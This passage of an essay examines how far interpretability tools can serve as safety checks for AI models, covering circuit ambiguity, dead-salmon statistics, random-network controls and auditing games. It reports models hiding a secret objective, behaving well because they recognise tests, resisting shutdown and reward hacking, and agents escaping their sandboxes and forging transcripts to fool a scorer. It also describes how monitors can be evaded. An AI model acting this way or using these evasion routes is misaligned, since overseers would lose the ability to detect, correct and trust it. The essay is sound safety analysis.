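Neurons 1 and 2 give the right answer for every input when the other two are set to zero. An analyst who found this pair might conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Neurons 3 and 4 also give the right answer without the first pair, and an analyst who found them might conclude that the network checks for "a without b, or b without a". A full account could include both circuits.

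It is harder to settle what neuron 1 represents. Its activations could record whether any input is 1, or how many inputs are 1. Suppose the analyst keeps only the first pair, gives the network (1, 0), and replaces neuron 1's activation with its activation on (1, 1), which is 2. If the neuron records whether any input is 1, the swap should not change the answer, and the network does still answer "yes". If it records how many inputs are 1, the swap should raise the score from 1 to 2, which also means "yes". The two interpretations predict the same answer after every swap of this kind.

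Researchers who exhaustively searched small networks found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests. One test replaced some of a network's activations with those from another input, then checked whether the output matched that of a proposed algorithm after the equivalent swap. Several algorithms could get a perfect score on the same network, and a single algorithm could match several different subspaces (sets of directions in the network's activations) equally well. A more powerful search would not have singled out one explanation, because all of them had already passed.

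A stricter test might have told the two explanations apart. In the example, the analyst could look at the score instead of the answer and see it rise from 1 to 2, which counts against "any". Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock and pizza networks in a similar way, by looking at the networks' confidence as well as their circles. So the claim that explanations aren't unique always depends on a particular set of tests. Two explanations that predict the same results for every possible measurement and intervention differ only in wording. If their predictions differ for even one, a researcher could in principle use it to choose between them, but nobody can try every intervention on a large model.

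Having several valid descriptions of a network may be harmless, just as a street address and a pair of coordinates can both identify a house. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour can use any explanation that does this well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats it as an open question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition. Those who want one can require an explanation to meet several criteria at once.

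Whether the choice is harmless depends on what people do with the explanation. In the example, either pair of neurons is enough to predict the network's answers. But an engineer who tried to disable the behaviour by removing neurons 1 and 2 would fail, because neurons 3 and 4 would still produce every correct answer. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also think that such ambiguity helps explain why the field is prone to false discoveries.

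### How long it takes to find a circuit

Even researchers who agree on exactly what they are looking for may not be able to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of layers of neurons, which transformers also contain. One of their problems is to find a circuit within a given size limit that by itself produces the same answer as the whole network on a given input. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, and testing a billion subsets per second would take about 40 trillion years.

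A cleverer method could skip most of the subsets, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. "Efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The problem remains hard even if the number of layers is limited, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Counting the circuits that would work is also intractable, so researchers may be unable to tell how many rival explanations they have missed.

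Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. You can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may itself require a search for an input where it differs from the network. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset often fail elsewhere.

These worst-case results show that every efficient method must fail on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like the ones people train. Researchers usually prove such results by constructing networks that encode puzzles known to be hard. There is no obvious reason why training on ordinary text would produce a network like that, and it may leave structure that makes the search easier. For example, if a network contains many small circuits that can each do the same job, a simple search is more likely to find one.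 Developers can also train networks to have structure that makes the search easier, as Gao and colleagues did when they made models with very few connections.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier to search than the worst case, but think the evidence so far suggests they are not. Existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or include unnecessary neurons, and their performance varies widely between tasks. This is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Researchers could also translate the single-input version of the search into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve many practical examples of it.

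Researchers can also try an easier problem, which is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without. The circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need. A method that removes neurons one at a time until the answer changes can find such a circuit in at most 100 tests on a network with 100 neurons. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the next one removed is a neuron it needs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components in a similar way, gives useful results because it is solving this easier problem. Checking for backups is also feasible within a small group of neurons, since ten neurons have only 1,024 possible combinations to remove, whereas 50 have about 10¹⁵.

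None of these methods is guaranteed to work on every network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks could contain behaviour that no efficient inspection would detect.

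## The comparison with medical imaging

None of these limits rules out a tool that finds most of a model's problems without explaining the whole model. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) compares such a tool to a "brain scan". It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would then train the model further to fix these problems and scan it again, as a doctor might use one MRI scan to diagnose a disease and another to see whether a drug is working.

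The same essay describes the field's aim as an MRI precise enough to "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". This goal is different from a checkup, and real MRI has never met it. A radiologist can find a brain tumour without knowing how the brain stores memories. Similarly, a checkup might find problems in a large model even if nobody ever fully explains how the model works.

### What MRI scans measure

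A structural MRI scan is a picture of anatomy. The scanner's magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat, and a radio pulse knocks them out of line. As they return, they give off signals that fade at different rates in different tissues, so a tumour stands out from the healthy tissue around it.

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly. Blood brings more oxygen to parts of the brain where nerve cells are working harder. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains that researchers measure the local difference in oxygen supply between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at a blank screen. They divide the brain into small blocks called voxels, each usually containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. The blood takes several seconds to respond to changes in their activity.

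A neural network's weights correspond to anatomy and its activations to brain activity. Probes, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all read activations, so they are more like fMRI than structural scans. This weakens the comparison, because doctors diagnose disease mainly from structural scans, while fMRI is mostly a research tool.

Doctors trust structural scans because they have spent decades comparing them with later evidence. A surgeon removes a suspicious lump and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. An autopsy may reveal a tumour that the scan missed. If a patient stays healthy for ten years after a clear scan, the scan was probably right. From enough cases like these, doctors can calculate a scan's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of people without the disease whom it wrongly flags). They need a source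 other than the scan to establish who has the disease, but they don't need a theory of the whole body.

### What could replace surgery and autopsy

AI researchers can create some test cases with known answers by deliberately putting flaws in models. Amodei describes an exercise in which a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Hospitals do something similar when they calibrate scanners with "phantoms", objects whose contents they already know. But a phantom shows only that the scanner can detect what somebody put in it, and a flaw that develops during ordinary training may look quite different inside the network from one that researchers put there.

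Researchers can also test a tool on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues did this and found that most autoencoder designs recovered few of the features they had put in. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because the data is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few features, which may not be true of real activations.

The closest equivalent to an autopsy is an investigation after an AI system has done something harmful. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in this kind of forensic work, including on an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Records of what the model did don't depend on any interpretability tool, so they can confirm that an attack took place, but not why. To find out why, investigators examine the model's activations, often with the same tools they would want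 the autopsy to validate, much as if a pathologist could examine a tumour only by scanning it again.

Long-term outcomes are also of limited use. Developers replace their models within months, and waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to check whether a test for catastrophic behaviour works.

Deception is probably the hardest case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that evaluating a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have them. Suppose a coding model reports that it ran the tests when it didn't. It may have been trying to mislead the user, lost track of what it had done, or just produced the sentence that usually ends such a report. The false statement is the same each time. The cases differ in what happened inside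 the model, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal. The paper considers several ways round the problem and judges them worthwhile but insufficient by themselves.

In 2025, Amodei acknowledged that the practice was immature, and he opposed legally requiring AI scans partly because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. A law could hardly set a minimum sensitivity for the scans, for example, because nobody can measure how sensitive they are.

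### The dead salmon

Brain imaging also shows what can go wrong when researchers can't easily check their findings. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported an fMRI study of a single dead salmon. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during the rests in between. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 had a significantly stronger signal during the photographs, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

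This happened because the team ran so many tests. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 times. That is strict for one test, but it allows about eight false positives across 8,064 tests, and about 130 across the 130,000 voxels of a typical human scan. Noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so false positives can form a clump that looks like an active brain region. Ignoring isolated voxels, which researchers hoped would screen out false positives, does not remove these clumps.

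The remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. In the simplest version, a researcher who accepts a 5% risk of any false positive divides that risk by the number of tests, so each of the 8,064 voxels must pass a threshold of about 1 in 160,000. Bennett and colleagues used two more refined corrections, and no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the threshold considerably.

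All the major fMRI software packages already offered these corrections, but researchers often didn't use them. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* it changed how people in the field think about correcting their results. Other problems remained, and Science News' *Trawling the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher as saying that many published fMRI findings "are unlikely to replicate".

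Someone searching a language model faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a researcher has eight lies and eight honest answers from Llama 3.1 8B and looks for a neuron whose activation is positive on every lie and negative on every honest answer. If the signs were as random as coin tosses, each neuron would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The model has 458,752 neurons, so about seven would pass by chance, and each would seem to detect lies perfectly until the researcher tested it on new answers.

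### Explanations of random networks

Méloux and colleagues made an AI counterpart of the salmon by giving the language model BERT random weights. Without training, it couldn't have learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for links between its activations and whether each review was positive. An uncorrected analysis found many statistically significant links, and a simple probe could classify the reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

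Correcting for the number of tests removes those correlations, as it did for the fish, but it doesn't remove a problem that Méloux and colleagues found in a larger experiment. They trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the normal BERT and 100 copies with random weights. At every layer, the probe on the normal model beat guessing by a wide margin but did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies, although it came closer to doing so in the later layers.

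A random network can do this because it still gives each word its own list of numbers. The average of those lists shifts slightly in one direction if a review contains "awful" and in another if it contains "superb", and the probe learns which shifts go with which verdict. Unlike the salmon's signal, which was noise, the signal in the random network is real information from the words in the review, but only the probe works out the sentiment from it.

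Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and asking how often they score as well as the original:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the original, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. If none match, p is about 0.01. Even with only 20 copies, p is below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none match.

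Some probe results hold up under this test. When probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers still beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, as it processed their names. Before the first layer, the probe already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, because the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token contain some geographic information. Passing those lists through randomised layers lowered the figure to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network the difference was clear, so the trained layers do add something, but less than a comparison with guessing alone would suggest.

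Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model described a sample of the features and then used each description to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

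Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models depended less on any particular token, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature for the word "ship" is easy to describe and to recognise from its description, so it gets a high score whether or not the model has learned anything about ships. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of chess-playing models did find much better features in trained models than in random ones. They suspect that language is unusual because its concepts already appear as rare, separate pieces, which a random network passes on.

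Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the model. In one version, they started the autoencoder's dictionary with random directions and let each direction move no more than about 37 degrees from where it began. Autoencoders with restrictions of this kind scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of making precise changes to the model's knowledge. A move of 37 degrees is enough for a direction to take on a good part of a real feature, so this version was not purely random. Still, such similar scores are poor evidence that ordinary autoencoders have found the model's features.

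Experiments that intervene on a network can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that a popular family of methods, which swap activations to check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, can generally find such algorithms in random networks too. They call comparison with random networks a low bar. A finding that fails this comparison should be doubted, but one that passes may still be one of several explanations that fit equally well.

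Some of these controls take no more computing than running the model once, so limited compute is a weak excuse for omitting them. Researchers can also choose a control to suit the question. For instance, they can reset a single block of layers to test whether an effect depends on that block.

### Reverse inference

A signal can pass all these tests and still mean something other than what its label suggests. Showing people fearful faces reliably activates the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. Amygdala activity alone is therefore not enough to conclude that someone is afraid. Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for inferring a mental state from brain activity.

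Researchers have made this mistake across whole literatures. Early studies found that part of the anterior cingulate cortex responds when a task creates mental conflict, and many later papers treated its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, researchers then found that effort activates the same area without any conflict. In medicine, the mistake could lead to a false diagnosis. *Strategies to solve the reverse inference fallacy in future MRI studies* gives the hypothetical example of a patient with schizophrenia and a patient with a brain injury who show the same activity while reciting words from memory. A doctor couldn't tell from the activity alone which condition a patient has.

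Reverse inference can still be valid, but how far to trust it depends on what else produces the same pattern. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* analyses many experiments together, so that activity in a region that responds to almost everything is treated as weak evidence of any particular mental process.

AI researchers make a reverse inference whenever they infer what a model is doing from the label on an active feature. Suppose someone instructs a model to lie in 500 conversations, finds a direction that is active in all of them and names it "deception". Later, the direction is active while an AI agent negotiates a contract. The agent may be deceiving the other party, but it may also suspect that the other party is deceiving it, or have read a clause about fraud.

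The researcher has better ways to find out than a neuroscientist would. They can search billions of words for everything else that activates the direction, building a far larger atlas than anyone could make of the brain. They can also suppress the direction and check whether the agent's offer changes. If it doesn't, the label is probably wrong, or the direction isn't affecting this decision.

### Full access to a microprocessor

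This access is the main advantage AI researchers have over doctors and neuroscientists. AI researchers can record every activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same input from the same starting point as often as they like. No one can return a patient's brain to its state before a scan, or make copies of it with the connections shuffled. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to move into interpretability partly because the data is much easier to collect.

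In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much they could understand from access alone. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers know how it works at every level. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out all its connections, so all 3,510 transistors could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain with three behaviours, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

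They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and a similar number were necessary for none. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. Each of these helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and the others didn't, but a careless analyst could have concluded that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

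Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. A method for detecting which regions influence others found some real connections but missed at least one obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few main patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but identifying them explains little about how the chip executes a program.

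Several of these traps are probably familiar to interpretability researchers. Ablating a component of a network is the same experiment as disabling a transistor. It can overstate a part's role, as when a transistor that every game needs gets credit for all of them. It can also understate the role of a network component that has a backup, because removing that component may change nothing in the output.

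Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they had used the methods naively and recorded the chip only as it started each game, and that a brain isn't a processor. They also noted that disabling transistors would have revealed more about a single operation if they had made the chip repeat it, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. The best circuit research already uses both approaches. The quotation-mark task isolates a single computation, and researchers studying modular addition could draw on well-known mathematics. Neither approach is available for most of what a large model does, because nobody knows in advance which operations it contains.

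They also suggested that neuroscientists test their methods on systems they already understand before trusting them on the brain. Planted flaws and random networks serve the same purpose in AI.

### When most alarms are false

Even a scan that researchers had properly validated could raise mostly false alarms if the problem were rare. Take an invented example. A model tries to deceive its user in one conversation in 1,000. A scan of its activations has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

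| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The scan is accurate, but honest conversations are so much more common than deceptive ones that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the deceptive ones it catches.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. If people review the flagged conversations, they have to read only 1,098 of the 100,000 and miss only one of the cases they were looking for. But if each alarm automatically shuts down a customer's service, ten out of eleven shutdowns are mistakes.

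Doctors deal with the same problem by following a positive scan with a different test, such as a biopsy. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, a second test as accurate as the first would leave about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. But two probes that read the same activations could both wrongly flag a conversation about a spy novel as deception, and the second would then add little.

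The false alarm rate is also easier to measure than sensitivity. Researchers can estimate false alarms from a large collection of ordinary conversations, since nearly all of them are honest. To estimate sensitivity, they need many confirmed cases of deception. Even if a scan caught all 300 of 300 confirmed cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. Those cases would also have to resemble the deception developers worry about, and Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can confidently label even a suitable set of examples today.

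A developer who scans a new model before releasing it also faces the problem that nobody knows how common hidden flaws are among models. An alarm from this scan would be right 9% of the time if one model in 1,000 had the flaw, and about 92% of the time if one in ten did. Doctors can look up how common a disease is among similar patients, but AI developers have only a few models to go on, all different, and no confirmed diagnosis for most of them.

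### Treatment and the second scan

In Amodei's comparison, the patient is scanned again after treatment. The second scan is as trustworthy as the first, because detecting a disease doesn't make it harder to detect again.

A model can change in that way without any intention to hide. Suppose developers find signs of deception, retrain the model, scan it again and repeat this until the scan is clean. They will stop at the first version that passes. That version may have stopped deceiving, or, like a model trained against a probe, it may only have changed in a way that the scan doesn't detect. For this reason, Amodei would have developers use scans sparingly and keep them out of training, like a hidden exam. A clean result after ten rounds of retraining is weaker evidence than a clean result on the first scan, even with the same scanner.

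## How much understanding safety checks need

Developers already use interpretability to check models that nobody fully understands. Investigators can show that a model has a flaw by finding and confirming it, but to show that the flaw is absent, they need to know that their search would have found it if it existed. Incomplete tools have often helped find flaws, but they have rarely supported a claim that a flaw is absent.

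### A model with a secret objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a flaw in a model without being told what it was. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective and had four teams investigate it, an exercise they called an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The objective exploited a common way of training chatbots, in which a second network, the reward model, scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, so some habits raise an answer's score without improving it. In the training described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first read invented documents about some 50 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit most of them and to hide this. According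 to the documents, reward models also gave very low scores to answers that admitted to such flaws, so hiding them also helped the model score well.

The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and search its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The extra access therefore helped, but the game doesn't show how much of that help came from interpretability, since searching the training data could reveal much of the answer.

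AI agents can repeat the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. The researchers report that interpretability and data search were both key to winning. However, they had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

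Sheshadri and Gupta's team rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and tried to expose it without looking inside. They had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and they had it continue a text about an assistant that was behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had found that the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and the second in 11.4%. The second rate is high enough that investigators could have caught the original model with black-box methods alone. Both methods essentially failed on the rebuilt model.

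In the rebuilt model, one sparse autoencoder feature was active both where the model exploited a bias and on the invented documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not have revealed the secret. The team didn't run a new game and doesn't know whether the feature would have helped an investigator.

### Larger tests of auditing tools

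A single model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

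| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of an answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

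Honesty steering did badly because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued the false confessions. In other cases the tool gave a useful clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders could solve a similar auditing task even without the misaligned model's training data.

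A white-box tool can also get credit for information that an investigator could have obtained by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions. Each decision depended on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt, such as whether logging was on. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

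When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, the most useful tools estimated how much a small change in each fact would affect the decision, and they raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools mainly showed which facts the prompt contained, but the investigator needed to know which ones the model was using.

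These behaviours were planted, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code that returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

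The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked another AI to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools usually detected both the concept that the edit altered and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

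The study allowed only reading, because anyone who could intervene on the model could have run the experiment, so its results are not evidence against steering or ablation. They do suggest that success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, among medical models with a planted bias, those that put the bias into words more often were also much easier to catch with black-box methods (a correlation of 0.79). A tool's score in such a game therefore depends partly on how readily the planted flaw shows, which is another reason for caution about these games.

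### When a model recognises a test

The best-known practical success came from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to misbehave, and the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations and ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8%.

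This is strong evidence that the score of 0% was misleading. The model could misbehave in those situations, and changing its internal state was enough to make it do so. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that basic steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

The 8% rate comes from tests containing temptations that people seldom create, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Even in the tests, steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. But subtracting a direction can disturb other things the model represents, and some of the misbehaviour might be a side effect. If the rate had stayed at 0%, that wouldn't have shown the model was safe, because the direction might have missed the part of the awareness that affected the model's behaviour.

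DeepMind's shutdown investigation needed less understanding of the model. Gemini's written reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority, and a clearer prompt ended its resistance to shutdown. As in the Sonnet audit, the team changed the suspected cause and watched the behaviour. The cause was easier to change in DeepMind's case, because a developer can clarify an ambiguous instruction in one sentence. A model that suspects it is being tested has no reason to believe a prompt that says it isn't.

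Reading the reasoning worked because Gemini wrote down what was confusing it, which models may do less often in the future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Monitors and investigations in 2026

Anthropic now monitors its models' activations while people are using the models. This is meant to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, and it supplements other safeguards, such as reading what the model writes. Some of the monitors build on the tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet trust those tools as a primary line of defence.

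In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* addressed the narrower problem of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect the signal in real time. Cheating is an easier target than deception in one respect, because people can often check afterwards whether a program really solved the problem or only fooled the test. A monitor for cheating can therefore have reasonably trustworthy labelled examples.

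Anthropic's interpretability team also uses its tools to investigate incidents. For each one, it has to explain only a single event. Lindsey considers telling the public about the causes part of the work.

Investigators examined OpenAI's most serious incident without using interpretability. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by the independent evaluator METR mentions activations or interpretability. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and couldn't query the main model involved.

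The agents had looked for ways to forge or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry takes this as a reason to read activations as well. But OpenAI says its ordinary monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running. Storing the transcripts where the agents couldn't reach them would also have prevented the forgeries. The case supports running existing monitors more than it supports any particular white-box method, though a second source of evidence would have made METR's job easier.

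Nobody knows exactly how much protection such monitors give. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Neel Nanda gave the main reason for modest expectations in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". A deceptive computation could be in the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, or use directions that nobody has labelled. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but still thinks interpretability tools would be worth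 the investment even if they only made earlier systems safer.

A model can pass an audit and still have a substantial chance of being flawed. Suppose that 100 of 200 models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 58% of flaws, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false alarms. It catches 58 models and passes 142, of which 42 are flawed. A model that passes therefore has a 30% chance of being flawed, down from 50% before the audit. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22.2%. At that rate, a model that passes has a 44% chance of being flawed, so the developer learns almost nothing from the audit.

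Even these figures are generous, because the AuditBench agent knew that there was a behaviour to find. It also always made ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how an auditor would decide that a model has no such behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that decision by including two harmless models along with three saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent, without knowing which was which, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

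The saboteurs had also not been trained in concealment, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that Anthropic's audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company. This is still a useful claim that something is absent. The researchers could make it because they narrowed the flaw to a kind they could reproduce and then showed that their method caught it, which they couldn't do for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

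An incomplete tool can also show that a claim that something is absent from a model is wrong. Developers usually test unlearning with questions on the subject, and if the model fails them, the knowledge seems to be gone. Shone and Dunlap examined models after cybersecurity unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour on certain inputs. Finding that one mechanism was enough to cast doubt on the test scores. To establish that a model had forgotten, they would have had to rule out every other way of storing the facts.

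### Interpretability as a test set

Repeated use of a safety check can make a clean result even less informative. Amodei wants interpretability to be a test set for alignment, like the examples that researchers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. Developers would make the model safer by other means, then use interpretability to check whether they had succeeded.

A tool can lose its value even if developers never use its output as a training signal. Suppose a scan misses a certain flaw 5% of the time, and a developer tries ten times to train the flaw away and fails each time. If the scan's mistakes on the ten versions are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a developer who releases the first version to pass will often release a flawed model.

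This policy is hard to keep to because developers want to act on what they find. Lindsey's team hopes to catch misbehaviour during training as well as afterwards. Acting on an alarm need not spoil the monitor if developers use the alarm to find the cause. For example, if a probe for reward hacking goes off during a programming exercise, they can look for the loophole in the exercise and close it. Punishing the model for each alarm would bring back the problem of training against a probe.

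Developers could also use one tool for everyday work and reserve another for the final audit. This works only if the two tools miss different problems, which is hard to arrange when both read the same activations. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, steering was informative partly because the model had not been trained to avoid that check. If a developer trained later models to keep activity along the same direction low, subtracting that direction might change nothing, and test results could return to 0% while the models still recognised every test.

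## Whether understanding must come before dangerous capabilities

Unreliable safety checks are a more serious problem if researchers have little time to improve them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei warned that they might have only a year or two, and described the situation as a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

### The argument for a race

Amodei's argument has five premises:

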